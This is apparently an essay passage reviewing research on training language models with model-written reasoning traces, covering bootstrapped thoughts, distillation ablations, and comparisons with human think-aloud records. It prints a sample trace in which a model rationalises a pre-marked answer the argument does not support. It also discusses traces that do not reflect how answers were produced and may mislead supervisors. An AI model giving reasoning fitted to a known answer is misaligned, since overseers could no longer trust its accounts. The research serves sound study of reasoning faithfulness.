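The model also learns to infer the thought $Z$ from the passage $X$. Each training example puts the thought before or after the passage with equal probability. Putting it before teaches the model to think first, and putting it after teaches the model to reconstruct thoughts. The trained model can then write thoughts for more texts and train on those. Repeating this process improved a model with about a billion parameters for at least three rounds.

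In a separate test, a model of about the same size solved 25.4 per cent of MATH problems when trained with thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini, against 5.7 per cent when trained on the raw texts. Training on step-by-step paraphrases of the texts gave 19.4 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the gain did not require reconstructing anyone's thoughts.

### A trace written backwards

One of the traces that Zelikman and colleagues print shows what can go wrong when a model knows the answer in advance. Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the question is where he might have been. The options include an airport and a train station, and the answer key has the train station. In shortened form, the model's trace goes:

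1. The answer must be a place where Billy could have waited for his wife.
2. People can wait for flights at an airport.
3. Therefore, the answer is the train station.

The only argument in the trace supports the airport. This model had seen some marked answers during training, and Zelikman and colleagues think it learned that the marked answer is always right. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep the trace.

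Usually it is harder to tell that the reasoning was fitted to an answer the model already had. If the marked answer suits the argument, the trace reads well, but the model still hasn't had to choose between the options. It only had to justify the marked answer in a sentence or two, whereas a person who didn't know the answer would have had to search for it.

Reconstructed thoughts have a similar weakness. Ruan and colleagues used documents that included an informal tutorial on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with a few new axes. The tutorial tells readers to find the axis with the largest sum of squared distances. GPT-4o-mini supplied a thought for this passage about covariance matrices, eigenvalues and the Rayleigh quotient. That is useful background, but there is no reason to believe the tutorial's author was thinking about it. Ruan and colleagues describe the synthetic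 thoughts as typically consistent and clean, which people's thoughts seldom are while they work something out.

Bad reasoning also passes the filter when the model hasn't seen the answer, because the model can guess correctly. The commonsense questions have five options. Suppose a model understands 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest. It gets about 12 of the other 60 right by luck, so 12 of the 52 traces that pass the filter, or 23 per cent, contain no real argument. With two options, the figure would be 43 per cent.

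More attempts make lucky guesses a bigger problem. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing the answer to a question it doesn't understand, its chance of being right at least once in ten tries is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues found that making more attempts, with more randomness, was a poor substitute for marked answers. In arithmetic, the model's working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

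### A test for shallowness

Process data are shallow for a task if they don't help a learner or reader make the decisions the task requires, such as which approach to try, whether to trust a result, and when to give up. An experiment could test whether data are shallow in this sense.

To test whether a model learns more from full traces than from finished solutions, a developer can train one copy on the traces and another on the solutions alone, then compare them on new problems. If both do equally well, the rest of the trace taught the first copy nothing useful. A person may instead read a trace to decide whether to believe its conclusion. The trace is useful to her if reading the reasoning lets her tell right answers from wrong ones.

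People's explanations can fail these tests too. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same answers, they preferred the model's explanations to ones people had written for an earlier dataset. But that dataset was poor, and more than 150 of its explanations read "This word was most relevant".

### What happens when the dead ends are missing?

Li and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the test for learners. They took 4,618 QwQ traces with correct answers, each with a long stretch of thinking and a tidy worked solution. Another model divided the thinking into steps, starting a new one wherever QwQ backtracked, checked its work or otherwise changed direction. The researchers then made several altered versions of the thinking and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on each.

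| Training data | MATH, 500 problems (%) | Average of four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 56.7 |
| Original traces | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 81.8 | 56.1 |
| Thinking deleted, worked solution kept | 79.2 | 49.5 |
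| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 77.0 | 44.5 |

The original traces beat the worked solutions alone by 16.8 points, so they weren't shallow for competition mathematics. Training on the solutions alone made the model worse than it was before. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs examples of errors and dead ends, and of how to recover from them.

Length explains part of the difference, because a model trained on short solutions also writes less before it answers. But traces with steps from other problems were about as long as the originals, and only the traces with no correct digits gave a worse result, so a student model seems to need steps that follow from one another.

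The lack of dead ends is a good explanation of why worked solutions teach so little about reasoning, but it can't be the main fault of traces from models like R1 and QwQ, which often backtrack. Developers should also be wary of dead ends written on request. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which concerns ways to make a model's outputs harder to distil, includes a prompt that tells a model to try a wrong method, state a specific wrong number, retract it and then solve the problem correctly. The result looks like a failed search, but because the model was told to make the mistake, a student model trained on it could learn to announce mistakes without learning to notice them.

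### Copying the style of reasoning

Training on some of the altered traces made the student sound more thoughtful but no more accurate. When Li and colleagues deleted two thirds of the thinking steps, the student used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5 per cent. When they shuffled the steps, more than 92 per cent of the student's answers opened with words like "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

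Those traces were damaged on purpose. The evidence that ordinary distillation has the same effect is more mixed. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much models wrote about each problem with how long people took to solve it. Teacher models wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was much weaker for student models trained by imitation. The paper compares this to a cargo cult because the students reproduce the length of the reasoning without its logic.

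*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorts the steps in models' mathematical reasoning by the kind of thinking involved. In R1's traces, 18.6 per cent of steps evaluated earlier work, compared with 14.1 per cent for a distilled student with seven billion parameters and 9.3 per cent for one with eight billion. But the figure for the smallest student, with 1.5 billion, was 21.0 per cent, so distillation doesn't always reduce checking. These percentages also don't measure how well the models checked their work.

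However, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found more signs of exploration in a distilled model than in one trained only by reinforcement learning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the distilled model often tried something, doubted it and went back, while the other model almost never used words like "wait" or "maybe". The word counts are weak evidence, since training on Li and colleagues' damaged traces raised them too.

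A student model may also do badly because the teacher's style doesn't suit it. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, from 2026, reports that a stronger model's polished solutions often got higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions, yet were worse for training the small model. The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* similarly suggests that imitating another model can do harm because a model reasons poorly in habits it didn't develop itself. Qwen models, for instance, normally set out mathematics with a lot of formatting, but stopped doing so after training on a Llama model's outputs. If a mismatch in style can lower accuracy, a drop in accuracy after distillation doesn't prove that the traces were shallow.

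### Model traces beside think-aloud records

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human and machine reasoning. It lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in a reasoning trace.

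The paper's first version, from November 2025, covered about 170,000 model traces but only 54 think-aloud records. It reported that people nest ideas in hierarchies and monitor their own thinking, while "models rely on shallow forward chaining", meaning they reason step by step from the given facts. The current version has 192,212 model traces and 1,346 think-aloud records. The people and 15 models solved the same 30 everyday problems, which needed no expertise.

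With the larger sample, Kargupta and colleagues revised that contrast and now conclude that models show nearly all the elements of human reasoning but use them differently, mainly in how they monitor and control their own reasoning. The table gives the average score for several elements, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for trace length.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
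| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| Organising ideas in a hierarchy | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Using abstract concepts | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Noticing one's circumstances | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Models now score higher than people on hierarchies, so that part of the original claim no longer holds. But they still tend to start solving problems immediately. In diagnosis problems, 45 per cent of model traces began by reasoning forward from the facts, whereas successful traces typically began by picking out the relevant features.

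The difference in monitoring is clearest on problems without a fixed procedure or a checkable answer. On these, people paid slightly more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge than they did on well-defined problems, and checked their work about as often. The models did less of all three. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves from training on answers a program could verify. That fits the pattern, though the study didn't vary the training to test it. If they are right, model-written traces will contain the least monitoring in fields like strategy and philosophy, where developers have the fewest other ways to teach it.

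The comparison has limits. People who think aloud leave out practised steps, so their records understate how much they reasoned. The participants here were also ordinary people from a recruitment website, and experts might differ from models in other ways. Some problems put the participant in a situation, such as feeling hurt by a friend who is slow to answer texts. People can draw on their own feelings about that, which may explain part of the difference in self-assessment.

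### Traces that don't reflect what produced the answer

In the same data, people's reasoning was usually less coherent when they got a problem wrong, with an average score of 1.02 against 1.81 when they were right. For the models, the difference was only 0.18. A reader could often tell from a person's think-aloud record that something had gone wrong, but a model's failed reasoning read almost as smoothly as its successful reasoning. Verification was a better clue to whether a model had failed, scoring 0.79 on the same scale in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

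A trace can read well and still have little to do with how the model found its answer. This is hard to study in ordinary language, so *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used mazes and a standard search procedure called A*. A* keeps an open list of squares to explore and a closed list of squares already explored. At each step, it explores the open square with the lowest total of $g$, the distance travelled from the start, and $h$, an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The record of the search includes every wrong turn, and a program can check each line of it.

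A model trained on correct records could still give a correct path after an invalid search. Training on records from other mazes worked about as well as training on the right ones. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as a model's thoughts, concludes that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than the text's meaning.

The maze result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose student model got much worse when they inserted steps from other problems into its training traces. But those insertions meant that one line no longer led to the next, while a complete trace from another maze is still a coherent search. Both results fit the idea that student models learn regular patterns. However, the maze models had one narrow task and a rigid format, so the finding may not apply to a large model that reasons in English.

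### Loss of variety

A collection of traces can be shallow even if every trace in it is good. Karpathy told Patel that samples from language models are "silently collapsed", meaning that each one looks fine but together they cover only a small part of what a person might think. He said that if you ask a model to reflect on a book chapter ten times, you get much the same reflection each time. A model that keeps training on its own output gets worse, because each round narrows the range further.

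For process data, this means a million traces might contain only a handful of ways to approach a problem. The missing approaches may be the ones an expert would use in an unusual case. Karpathy was describing his experience and gave no measurements. Kargupta and colleagues found that different models use the elements of reasoning with almost identical relative frequency, which is consistent with his view. But six of their 16 text models were distilled from R1, so some of that similarity is expected. Their measure also doesn't show whether two traces solve a problem in different ways.

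Karpathy thinks companies have tolerated the lack of variety in models' output because most tasks don't require variety. For example, a customer who wants a bug fixed doesn't need ten approaches. The lack of variety becomes a problem when a company uses the same model to write training data. Developers could reward a model for more varied output, but he expects that to be tricky because the model might start using rare words or a language of its own.

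### Why models learn from flawed traces

Despite these weaknesses, training on model-written traces works well. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 R1 traces and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems. It also improved by 8.1 percentage points on a programming test and by 6.0 on MATH. Two other projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, got large gains from about a thousand traces or fewer.

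Traces can help a model even when they are wrong. Li and colleagues' student model lost only 3.2 points on average when every trace reached a wrong answer. *Style over Substance* (2025) found that synthetic traces imitating the stylistic patterns of successful reasoning improved performance even after the researchers altered them to lead to wrong answers.

A trace with a wrong answer can still be useful. If the mistake comes near the end of a long solution, most of the steps are still sound. But that can't explain why the student did well with 70 per cent of the digits replaced, because those traces were full of false arithmetic.

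A better explanation is that the student already knew the mathematics and learned from the traces how to use it, by writing at length and checking its work. Three other results from Li and colleagues support this:

- Changing less than 5 per cent of the model's parameters worked about as well as changing them all.
- The trained model did about as well on one attempt as the untrained model did when it made between 2 and 16 attempts and the researchers counted the best one. The untrained model could therefore already solve many of the problems, but not reliably.
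- Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10 per cent of the olympiad problems even with eight attempts each, gained little from the same kind of training.

A flawed trace can therefore teach a good habit, but the content of traces can still matter. Accuracy collapsed when Li and colleagues replaced every digit, and a model can't use knowledge it never had. If a chemist's trace is the only text in the training data that explains why a particular reaction fails, the model could learn any mistake in that explanation.

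The large gains from small datasets show that a few thousand traces can bring out an ability the model already has, but they don't establish whether the traces are deep. They are also poor evidence that such traces could replace an expert's record of judgements that the model can't yet make.

### Attempts to fix it

Kargupta and colleagues tried to bring out missing habits without training. For each type of problem, they identified which elements tended to follow one another in successful traces. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn this pattern into written instructions, which they put before the problem. For the five most capable models tested, accuracy rose by 9.7 points on open-ended problems, and by 18.8 on dilemmas alone. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem, perhaps because they couldn't follow a plan and solve a problem at the same time.

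The gains support the view that capable models have useful habits they don't use without prompting. But the size of the gains is uncertain on problems without a verifiable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers the judge used for these problems, so the instructions may have steered models towards answers like Claude's.

Another remedy is to match the data to the model being trained. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* recommends choosing training examples that preserve the small model's own way of solving problems. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting Gemini's traces in the style of the model that will learn from them. The rewriter must change only the voice and keep the chain of reasoning and the final answer. This may make a trace easier to learn from, but it can't add an alternative that Gemini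 never considered.

Adding failed attempts to the data would address the missing dead ends more directly. A developer could have a model attempt a problem before showing it the answer, keep the real failures, and have it continue from them. The deletion experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, at least in mathematics. However, a model's failures might differ from the ones an expert learns to avoid.

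### When shallowness matters

Shallow traces do little harm if a developer mainly wants to get a model started on checkable tasks, as DeepSeek did with R1. Later training that rewards correct answers can fix bad habits the model picked up from the traces.

Shallow process data matters more when the result won't be checked later. A model that learns strategy from confident, well-organised justifications may become good at defending the first plan it thinks of, and a supervisor who reads its reasoning may find nothing wrong.

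Shallow process data is also a serious problem when the goal is to teach models something they don't know. A model can supply a plausible reason for an expert's decision, but only the real reason shows when to decide differently, as with the tutor who praised her pupils' effort.
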